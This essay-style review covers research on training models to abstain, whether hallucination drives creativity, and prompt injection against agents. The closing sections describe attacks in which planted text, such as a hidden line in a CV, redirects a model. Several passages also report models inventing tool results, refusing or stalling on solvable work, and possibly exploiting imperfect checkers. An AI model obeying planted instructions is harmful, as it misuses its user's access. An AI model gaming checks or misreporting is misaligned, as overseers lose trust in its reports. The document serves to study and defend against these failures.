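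p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The β term comes from the anchor, a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, v₀. If each question had an independent v, the model would settle near the right decision on each. But questions share the model's parameters, so an update that makes the model decline one question also makes it more likely to decline others.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. On average, answering an easier question earns 0.45 points and answering a harder one loses 3.4. Answering everything therefore loses about 1.5 points per question, and the quickest improvement is to answer fewer questions of both kinds. If p is the probability that the model answers, p(1 − p) shrinks from 0.25 when it answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers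 1% of the time. That factor multiplies both the reward for the questions the model can answer and the pull of the anchor, so neither gets the model answering again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.5 towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart, even though answering only the easier half would have earned 0.225 points per question.

Within ten updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in Che and colleagues' experiments stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually escaped this collapse, as their theory predicts can happen after a long delay. The proofs cover simplified models, not ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to write answers and refusals, so the claim that real models collapse for this reason rests on the experiments.

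GRPO, a popular training algorithm, adds another distortion. It samples a group of responses to each question, compares each reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. When the model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a wrong answer discourages answering exactly as much as a right one encourages it. The confidence threshold for answering then moves to 50% regardless of the penalty the developer chose, whereas a penalty of 4.5, for example, should have set it at 82%.

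Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found another reason why these groups of responses push a model to abstain. Early in training, most of the groups that could teach a model when to abstain contained abstentions and wrong answers but no correct ones, and abstaining always scores above average in such a group. In their runs with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on every question. All the responses in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from.

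### What KARL gains and what it gives up

KARL, the method Gao and colleagues propose, changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one response in the group is correct, the question counts as solvable, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstaining earns 1 and an error earns −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a plain accuracy reward, which gives nothing for abstaining, so that the model practises recalling facts before it can start abstaining too often. In the second stage, all the questions use the new reward.

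These results come from training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 19,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions, and testing it on new questions from the same dataset.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy reward only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
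| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Compared with the untrained model, KARL cut wrong answers by 38.6 points and raised correct ones by 4. But the same model trained for accuracy alone got 56.3% right, so teaching it to abstain prevented most of the accuracy gain that training could have produced. Against that version, KARL lost 13.6 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided 27 errors, or about one correct answer lost for every two errors avoided. With Qwen2.5 7B as the starting model, it lost about one for every four, and with Llama on biomedical questions, a subject outside the training set, about one for every three.

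Fixed rewards gave 7.8 fewer correct answers than KARL and 5.2 fewer wrong ones, so they are the better choice when a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. KARL scores highest on the combined measure of reliability that Gao and colleagues use, but any such score depends on how heavily errors are weighted relative to abstentions.

The model must still abstain sometimes after the first stage. When that stage used the accuracy reward for every question, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because it had no abstentions to reward. Granite had the same problem with mathematics.

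### Comparing models that answer equally often

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tables like this one can't show which method abstains better. Its example compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model gives far more correct answers but also far more wrong ones. It might match the first model's 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of. A fair comparison therefore fixes the share of questions answered, known as coverage, and compares the error rate among the answers.

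In the KARL table, the version with fixed rewards answers 46% of questions and gets about 25% of those wrong. KARL answers 59% and gets about 28% of those wrong. We can't tell from this whether KARL is better at recognising its own errors, because the extra questions it answers are probably harder for both versions.

Zhang and colleagues compared fixed-reward training with a method that leaves the model unchanged. In that method, separate software estimates how likely each finished answer is to be right and withholds the doubtful ones. The best estimator they tried at this stage samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. The comparison covered three models and three sets of factual questions, with both methods answering the same share of questions. The original models would have got wrong 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined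 and 84.6% of those withheld using the estimator. Training improved the models' answers but not their choice of which questions to decline.

If so, a developer can train for accuracy alone and add the filter afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this with a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. When each method answered the same share of questions, the error rate among the filtered models' answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with fixed-reward training, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other methods of abstention training. The advantage over fixed rewards came from one model, Qwen3-8B. The other two models did slightly worse with the filter than with fixed rewards.

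The stronger argument for the filter is that a developer can change its threshold at any time, and so use one model for both a cautious medical product and a casual quiz. Abstention rewards seem to change behaviour either too little or too much. Changing the fixed abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 and retraining moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. Jha and colleagues had called the same reward a direct control knob, but their Granite model went from never declining to always declining over a similar range.

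A filter still has a drawback, because about 15% of the answers the external estimator withheld were correct. It also doesn't make a weak model reliable. When Llama answered 77% of Natural Questions, about a third of its answers were wrong under both fixed-reward training and the filter. However, these experiments separated the skill of answering from the decision to stay silent, so filtering can reduce hallucination without reducing the model's ability to answer.

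### How reasoning training affects abstention

Developers also train models to write out their reasoning before answering, and reward them when the final answer is correct. This training produced much of the models' recent progress in mathematics and programming. Two papers from 2025 found that it can weaken a model's ability to stop when it lacks the information it needs.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics and tested them on questions with no answer. In one question, someone has written consecutive numbers on a blackboard and erased one, and the model must find the erased number from the average of the rest. The original problem says that the numbers start with 1, but the altered version leaves this out. A model with ordinary reasoning training assumed there were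 18 numbers and answered 37. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable word problems before such training and 8% afterwards. The other models' refusal rates fell similarly.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and reward "I don't know" on those. The same model then declined 85% of the word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition, but stayed at 72% on a third test. Two of the other models improved about as much. The smallest model barely improved until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Higher shares reduced accuracy on answerable problems more, and at 50% Llama's average fell from 36% to 25%.

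This is some of the better evidence that developers can avoid the loss easily, but it covers a narrow skill. The reward teaches a model to recognise a question that has no answer. When a problem does have one, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to say that it can't solve it. After the training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. But Shi and colleagues measured accuracy only on mathematics, so their tests would not have detected whether a model had begun to refuse ordinary factual questions.

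Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested hallucination in agents in *The Reasoning Trap*. They gave models requests that required a particular tool, such as asking for the current time in a named village, and withheld that tool. A hallucinating model makes up a clock function and reports the time it supposedly returned. In a second test, the model had only one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B and also scored each on ordinary tool tasks.

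| Version | Score on tool tasks | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained on tool tasks without written reasoning | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained with written reasoning, then corrected | 0.34 | 55.8% | 71.4% |
| Trained with written reasoning | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100.0% |

The correction was a second round of training on pairs of responses, which taught the model to prefer admitting that a tool was missing and to prefer using an available tool over refusing. Instructing the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the first hallucination rate only to 87.5%. Training on school mathematics without any tools also increased invented tool calls, so the effect doesn't come only from practice with tools.

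Across the four versions, hallucination rises with skill, which looks like a trade-off. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but they tried only one instruction and one corrective method on one small model, which is too little evidence for so strong a claim. They also tested two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning switched off and on. With no tool available, reasoning raised the hallucination rate slightly, from 4.1% to 5.4% in the smaller model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the larger, so a reasoning model evidently need not invent tools 90% of the time. When given an irrelevant tool, though, both newer models hallucinated in more than half of cases.

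The timing of the correction may explain why models lost little in one paper and much more in the other. Shi and colleagues mixed unanswerable problems into the reasoning training, while Yin and colleagues tried to undo a habit that training had already formed. Neither group tested this explanation.

### How today's models balance knowledge and caution

The most useful figures on deployed models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

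On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference means it answers about 12% of questions wrongly. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57%. So when the most accurate model lacks the answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it abstains. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, which shows that a model can get a low rate with little knowledge if it abstains when it lacks the answer.

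Which of the two leaders is better depends on how much harm an error does. If Argon answers 48% of the questions correctly, its 4% error rate on the other 52% makes it wrong on about 2% of all questions. Per hundred questions, it then gives 31 fewer correct answers than Fable and about ten fewer wrong ones. Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That threshold would be about four times if Argon's accuracy were 40%, and slightly under two times if it were 60%.

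Fable would answer about 91% of questions in this comparison and Argon about 50%, so Zhang and colleagues' objection applies here too. If Fable gave only the half of its answers it was most confident in, its error rate might be as low as Argon's or lower.

Users can choose how much computation Fable spends on reasoning. Moving from the "high" setting to the maximum raises accuracy from 77% to 79% and the net score from 64 to 67, so wrong answers fall from about 13% to 12%. These gains are small, but they require more computation rather than more abstentions.

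The gains are large over a longer period. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, and only four of 40 models had a positive score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In a later ranking on the original version, Artificial Analysis put the best accuracy at 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate at 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. The best accuracy is now 79%, and the lowest hallucination rate is 4%. The current version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It drops those that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the change of version can't explain the rise in accuracy.

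So the 2025 frontier was not a permanent limit, though comparing different models doesn't isolate what any one of them loses by abstaining. In both rankings, the most accurate model was not the one with the lowest hallucination rate.

The benchmark also rewards caution more than most. In the overall index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% and the absence of hallucination for 5%. This is a step towards the scoring reform that Kalai and colleagues want, but the hallucination rate is an awkward measure to use because it can get worse when a model improves. If Fable replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a correct answer, its accuracy would rise to 80% and its wrong answers would stay at 12%. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same number of wrong answers would make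 up a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. Its overall index would fall slightly.

### Would users leave?

Even if developers can train or filter a model to abstain well, they may not want to sell it. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued this in *The Conversation* in 2025, in response to the OpenAI preprint on hallucination. If ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, Xing wrote, users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon it. On this view, the link between hallucination and usefulness is commercial, and better benchmarks won't remove it.

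Xing's evidence on behaviour comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City. People engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with displays of confident readings, even when the confident readings turned out to be wrong. This suggests that people prefer confidence, but it does not show that they would give up a chatbot for admitting uncertainty when it also writes their emails and fixes their code.

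The effect of a 30% abstention rate also depends on how many messages ask for facts. About one ChatGPT message in five is a request for information, so a model that declined 30% of those and nothing else would decline about 6% of all messages. The true share could be higher because some requests for guidance also depend on facts, or lower because many everyday questions are far easier than benchmark questions. Developers have already released models that often abstain on hard questions, such as GPT-5-mini and the two Gemini models, but this doesn't show how users respond to abstentions.

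A product can also have the model search when it is unsure, so the user waits briefly instead of getting no answer. This works only if a search tool is available and the model uses it honestly. The models in *The Reasoning Trap* often made up the tool's output instead.

The other option is for the model to answer and say how sure it is. Che and colleagues propose this to keep models from learning to stop answering. The model always answers and attaches a confidence c between 0 and 1. Besides a reward for being correct, it earns 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0.7, so it gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Because the model always answers, training always has something to correct. In their experiments, this method raised coverage, accuracy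 and the quality of the confidence reports.

The company that runs the product can then choose whether to withhold an answer with a confidence of 0.4, start a search, or show the answer with a warning. Xing's objection applies fully only to withholding the answer. The air-quality displays suggest that a warning may also discourage some people, but a user who sees an answer marked as doubtful can still check it.

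## Why new ideas and false statements come from the same process

When a model proposes a new theorem or molecule, or invents a stranger's birthday, it produces a plausible continuation that wasn't in the text it learned from. This is the best reason to think that developers can't remove hallucination without also removing originality. Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of the problem, in which a system must keep producing new strings while avoiding invalid ones.

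### A guessing game about an unknown language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between a generator and an adversary. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. Strings in the set are valid, and producing one outside it corresponds to hallucinating. The adversary secretly picks a language from a list the generator knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must produce a valid string that the adversary hasn't revealed. It gets no feedback on its answers. The generator succeeds if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes.

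A simplified version of the paper's example uses whole numbers instead of strings. One language on the list contains every whole number, including the negative ones. Each of the others contains every whole number from some starting point upwards. Suppose the adversary reveals 4, then −3, then 10. The generator can't determine whether the language starts at −3, starts at −50 or has no starting point, but 11 belongs to every language that fits the evidence. By always naming the number one higher than the largest revealed so far, the generator can produce valid new numbers forever without identifying the language.

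Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some generator succeeds for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t, their method takes the first t languages and drops those that conflict with the strings revealed so far. It then goes through the remaining languages in order and keeps only those contained in every earlier remaining language. The languages it keeps are nested, and the generator picks a string from the smallest.

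The true language eventually joins this nested sequence and stays there. An earlier language can exclude it only if that earlier language lacks some valid string. The adversary must eventually reveal that string, which eliminates the earlier language. From then on, the smallest language in the sequence is either the true one or a part of it, so the generator makes no more mistakes.

This result counts against the claim that creativity requires hallucination, since the generator produces endless new strings after a finite number of errors. But the generator may lose breadth, because the nested languages can keep shrinking and leave it drawing from a very small part of the true language. Machine-learning researchers use the term "mode collapse" for a similar failure, in which a system produces only a few of the many kinds of output it should.

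### What full breadth costs

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator can avoid this loss. Their generator sees random samples from the true language and, as the number of samples grows, must become able to produce every unseen valid string and no invalid ones. They prove that this is impossible for any list of languages that a learner can't tell apart using only valid examples. Most interesting lists are of this kind.

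In the number game, suppose the adversary has revealed every number from −3 to 10. A generator that might output −4 can hallucinate if the language starts at −3, but one that never outputs −4 lacks full breadth if the language has no start. The adversary can keep revealing only numbers from −3 upwards until the generator rules out everything lower, which it must eventually do in case −3 is the true start. Then the adversary reveals −4 and does the same again. If this goes on forever, the adversary reveals every whole number, and the generator wrongly rules out valid numbers infinitely many times.

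The theorem covers generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this includes any generator that writes one token at a time, and later work extended the result to other generators. The theorem is stated for generators with complete breadth, but the result still holds for a generator that misses a finite number of strings if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

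The most important condition is that the generator receives only valid examples. If it also receives invalid strings labelled as such, it can achieve full breadth without hallucination for every countable list. In the number game, a label marking −4 as invalid would establish that the language starts at −3. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training can supply this kind of information.

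Breadth is also a matter of degree. One way to measure it is to rank the strings of the true language by importance and count how many of the top n the generator ever produces. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) build on their earlier proof that, for every countable list of languages, a generator can stop making mistakes and still cover half of the true language by this measure. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the generator produces them. Requiring validity therefore doesn't reduce the breadth a generator can guarantee by this measure.

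A generator with high average coverage can still have large gaps. For example, if it skips the numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k for every k, it covers nearly all numbers, but the gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei therefore require good coverage in every long stretch. They prove that for some lists, any generator that stops making mistakes must leave ever larger regions almost empty. If neighbouring strings are texts on similar subjects, such a region could be a topic or style that the generator hardly ever produces.

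Their follow-up, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), considers how strings are arranged. If they lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best possible local coverage for every language on the list. Language models represent texts as points in a space of many dimensions. In two or more dimensions, a generator that achieves the best possible local coverage for one language may have to do worse for another, so its designer must choose which to favour.

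### More errors do not always buy more breadth

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets the generator make errors forever and limits only how often, because real models never stop hallucinating. This can make an otherwise impossible task possible. In one example, the strings are arranged in groups that branch like a tree. Each group at depth n holds n strings and leads to two further groups, and each language consists of all the strings along one endless path. Once the adversary reveals a string from a group, the generator can safely use the others in that group. When none are left, it has to guess which group comes next, and the adversary can always choose the other one. The generator therefore never stops making errors, but they become rare, with at most about 1,400 in the first million steps.

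For other lists, allowing more errors doesn't help. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a list for which a generator can stop making mistakes but covers a vanishing share of the language. It can't guarantee a larger share at any error rate. In a more extreme example, the list contains every infinite set of positive whole numbers. The adversary always reveals a number higher than any either player has named, so the generator never gets one right.

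These lists are all uncountable, so they contain too many languages to number. Every language that a finite grammar or computer program can define fits on a countable list, and there a generator can already cover half of the language with no lasting errors. The result refutes the general assumption that a system can always gain breadth by tolerating more errors, but it doesn't show that any real model is unable to gain breadth this way.

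The other theorems also need care when applied to real models. Kalavasis and colleagues count any string with nonzero probability as a possible output. A language model that samples without a cutoff can produce any text, because it gives every token some probability. Under their definition it always hallucinates, even if a false output would appear only once in a trillion years. A generator that succeeds in the limit might also make a billion mistakes before it stops making them. Users care about how often errors happen and how soon they stop.

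Breadth is also different from originality or quality. Nearly all valid proofs are pointless, so a mathematician would be happy with a narrow range of good ones. The theory therefore supports the fairly limited conclusion that a system that learns only from correct examples often can't cover everything correct without risking errors. Developers also train on incorrect examples, and they don't need complete coverage.

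### Does more hallucination make a model more creative?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger informal claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*: "mechanisms enabling creative generation necessarily increase hallucination risk." Their main example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 52%, 28% and 20%, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 91%, 7% and 2%.

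A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common whether the model is naming a character in a story, where many names would do, or giving a date of birth, where only one is right. This links variety to false statements because one crude setting is applied to both choices. Another method might reduce false statements without reducing variety.

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. DoLa adjusts the probability of each token by subtracting an earlier layer's predictions from the last layer's, which favours tokens whose probability rises between the two. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

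The models solved 199 programming problems with growing lists of banned techniques, and most of the models also wrote stories under up to 39 constraints. The measure of originality for programs was the share of techniques that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem, and for stories it was the variety of word sequences.

| Method | Change in originality, programs | Change in originality, stories |
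|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | up to +12.5% for the smallest model, mostly +2% to +4% for two others | about +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | mostly −0.5% to −2.5% | about −2% to −8% |
| Retrieval | between −5% and +3% | not tested |

None of the methods had much effect on whether the programs worked and obeyed the constraints, or on the quality of the stories. Banerjee and colleagues had expected all three to reduce creativity, but Chain of Verification increased it. They suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to explore alternatives, but they didn't test this explanation.

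They also didn't measure hallucination in these experiments. They relied on earlier evidence that the methods reduce it, so their results can't show how much originality a model gains or loses for each false statement it avoids. The scores are also weak measures of originality, because a program gets credit for an unusual technique even if it doesn't work, and a story can use varied wording without containing a new idea. Most of the effects are only a few per cent. Still, if reducing hallucination necessarily reduced creativity, all three methods should have lowered these scores, but only DoLa did consistently.

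### False descriptions of molecules

In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direct benefit from false statements. They gave language models the structure of a molecule, written as a line of text, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the molecule inhibits HIV. Some prompts also included a description of the molecule written by a language model, usually with many errors. Others included facts from PubChem, a public chemistry database, and some had no description.

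The paper tested seven models on five datasets. The score is the percentage chance that a model rates a random molecule with the property above a random one without it, so guessing scores 50. The table shows averages across the datasets. Its middle column shows results for the best of the three sets of model-written descriptions in the paper's main results.

| Model answering | No description | Best model-written description | PubChem facts |
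|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 57.5 | 64.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 59.4 | 62.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 53.7 | 45.5 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3 | 51.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 55.3 | 56.1 |

Six of the seven models did better with the best erroneous description than with none, but every model except Falcon3-Mamba did better with the facts than with that description. The two models that gained the most started with scores below 50, which is worse than chance. Swapping the yes and no answers of a model that scores 41.7 would raise its score to 58.3. Such a swap would have helped both Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-Mamba more than the descriptions did.

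The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the false statements. A description with errors can contain true and useful information too, and Yuan and colleagues didn't compare it with a corrected version. They collected 18,872 cases in which a description led Falcon3-Mamba to a correct and more confident answer, and found that 85% of the hallucinations in those descriptions misdescribed the molecule's structure. It's hard to tell whether these errors helped without knowing how common they were in the unhelpful descriptions.

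The temperature test is more informative because it measured both factual consistency and the accuracy of the predictions. As the temperature for Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the text became less factual, but the prediction scores changed by less than three points, with no steady trend. More hallucination brought no clear benefit here, though predicting a known property is a poor test of creativity.

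### When something else can check the output

False ideas do much less harm if something can reliably reject them. Suppose a model writes programs for a hard scheduling problem, and 2% of them work. A user who accepts the first one will be disappointed 98% of the time. Now add an automatic test that is never wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, and each attempt costs g to generate and c to check, the expected cost of a working program is

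(g + c)/p

If each attempt costs 10 cents to generate and 5 cents to check, and 2% of attempts succeed, a success takes an average of 50 attempts, or $7.50. If the attempts are independent, 200 of them cost $30 and give a 98% chance of at least one success.

Suppose the developer then makes the model more cautious, so it mostly sticks to familiar methods. It makes fewer mistakes on ordinary problems, but its success rate on this one falls to 0.1%, and the expected cost rises to $150. With a reliable test, the bolder model is far more useful, even though almost everything it proposes is wrong, because the test rejects the wrong proposals and they only add to the computing bill. The test also provides the examples of invalid output that were missing from the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues.

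The advantage depends on how much each check costs. If each candidate is a molecule that needs a $5,000 laboratory test, a 2% success rate means spending about $250,000 per success. Doubling the success rate would halve that cost, so the model's accuracy matters a great deal again.

The usefulness of generating many proposals and checking them also depends on how reliable the checker is. Suppose it accepts every good program but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals at a 2% success rate, it accepts 20 good programs and about ten bad ones. At a 0.1% success rate, it accepts one good program and still about ten bad ones. The rarer good ideas are, the more reliable the checker has to be. Developers who train a model against an imperfect checker may also teach it to exploit the checker's mistakes.

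AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is built around such a check. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best ones go into later prompts to be changed further. One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous method, from 1969, needed 49. Most changes can fail harmlessly because the system keeps only the versions that score best. Google DeepMind says the main limitation is that someone has to be able to write the scoring function.

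Mathematics allows even stricter checking, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean and reject any that doesn't follow. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean. In 2024, it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth.

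Readers can accept this proof without trusting Claude or knowing how many false steps it tried. They do have to trust Lean's checking program and confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. But Lean doesn't show which approach is worth trying. Alpöge guided the work until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

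Most requests to language models have no such check. In the ChatGPT usage figures that Rijo reported, practical guidance was the largest category, far ahead of programming, mathematics and data analysis. No program can test whether a diagnosis is right for a particular patient or whether a business plan will succeed, and the outcome may take years to appear. A lawyer can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, but judging whether the argument built on it would persuade a court takes much longer. Even a careful expert may not be able to determine whether a historical explanation is correct. In these tasks the user has to evaluate each idea, and a model that offers 50 ideas of which one is good may take more time than it saves.

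## Why a model that follows instructions can be misled by the text it reads

Prompt injection starts with the text a model reads. When someone asks a mail assistant to summarise the morning's email, the software around the model combines the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, with the user's request and the emails, in that order, into one long sequence of tokens. Short markers, which are also tokens, show where each part starts and ends.

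The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) points out that a standard model has only one embedding per token, so the word "delete" has the same embedding in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. To tell whether a sentence is a command, the model has to rely on the surrounding text and on patterns it learned in training. Developers also train assistants to follow instructions almost anywhere in the input, because users put their requests before, after and in the middle of the documents they paste.

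### The comparison with databases

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. A library's website might search its catalogue by taking whatever a visitor types and pasting it into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. If the visitor types SQL, the database may run it. Attackers have exploited this weakness, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the blank. The database never interprets that value as a command. If a visitor types a command to erase the catalogue, the database searches for a book with that title.

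In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have such a remedy. In the article's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in theirs telling the model to approve the application. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give the developers' instructions priority, but these measures add a distinction between instructions and data to a system that only predicts the next token.

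The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that someone without its powers can trick into using them. It recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software, for example by giving the model only as much access as the writer of the text it is reading would have. A model reading CVs would then have no more access than a job applicant.

This argument shows why nobody can guarantee that a standard model will treat a CV as data. It doesn't show how often a well-trained model will fail, since a model can learn that assistants don't follow instructions in CVs. The comparison with databases also leaves out a difference that matters for usefulness. People often want agents to act on the text they find, whereas a library never wants its database to act on a book title.

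### Instructions that users want the agent to follow

Most instructions in web pages, emails and documents are harmless, and many are necessary. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page with an instruction to log in first, which an agent must follow to buy anything.

Tests of prompt injection have often failed to show that an agent can become less useful when it ignores instructions in the text it reads. In AgentDojo, a widely used test, an agent could plan 91 of the 97 tasks from the user's request alone, so a safeguard that makes it ignore every instruction it finds appears to do almost no harm. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that an agent can finish only by following at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. Two filters that screen incoming text could not distinguish the helpful instructions from planted ones, and the agents then completed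 almost none of the tasks.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found a similar problem in models that developers had trained to resist prompt injection. In one task, the user asks an agent to change a password without further help from the user, and the website requires a verification code. The original model finds the code with its tools and completes the task, while the trained model asks the user for it. They suggest that such training penalises the model for obeying planted instructions in tool results but rarely rewards it for following legitimate ones there, so the model learns to use tool results as information without acting on their guidance.

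Vulnerability also depends on how much the user delegates, because leaving more to the model saves the user work but gives an attacker more influence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into three levels. Some state the action and all its details. Others state the action but leave the details to a document, such as a request to pay a bill whose amount is in a file. The rest leave the action itself to the document, such as a request to do whatever a note says. Attacks succeeded much more often on this last kind than on the other two. Ma and colleagues judge that typical use leans towards the less specific requests, because users don't want to spell everything out.

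### One sentence in three situations

Suppose an agent reads the sentence "Install version 2.1 before you continue."

| User's request | Where the sentence appears | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the program by following its guide | The maker's guide | Install version 2.1 |
| Summarise the guide | The maker's guide | Report the step, but install nothing |
| Set up the program by following its guide | A stranger's comment below the guide | Don't install anything on the comment's authority |

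An agent that installs the program in either of the last two cases has wrongly obeyed text it read, even if the writer meant no harm. The sentence is identical in all three cases, so a filter that checks only the sentence can't always give the right answer. The second case differs from the first in what the user asked for, and the third differs from the first in who wrote the sentence. The user chose to rely on the maker but not on the commenter.

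*On Task, Off Track* (2026) sets out the usual rule for such cases. System instructions take precedence over the user's, and the user's take precedence over anything in third-party content. That content can guide the agent through a task but can't by itself authorise the agent to depart from it. This rule gives the right answer in all three rows, but the agent still has to judge what the user's request covers.

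Researchers draw that boundary in different places. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that checks for prompt injection using written rules, treats instructions in an email from Alice as benign if the user asked the agent to read Alice's email. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) describe a very similar case in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, where a user asks for a summary, Daniel asks for a confirmation in an email, and the model sends one. They count this as a failure, but their system prompt forbids the model to act on requests in emails. Without that ban, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model should reply to Daniel.

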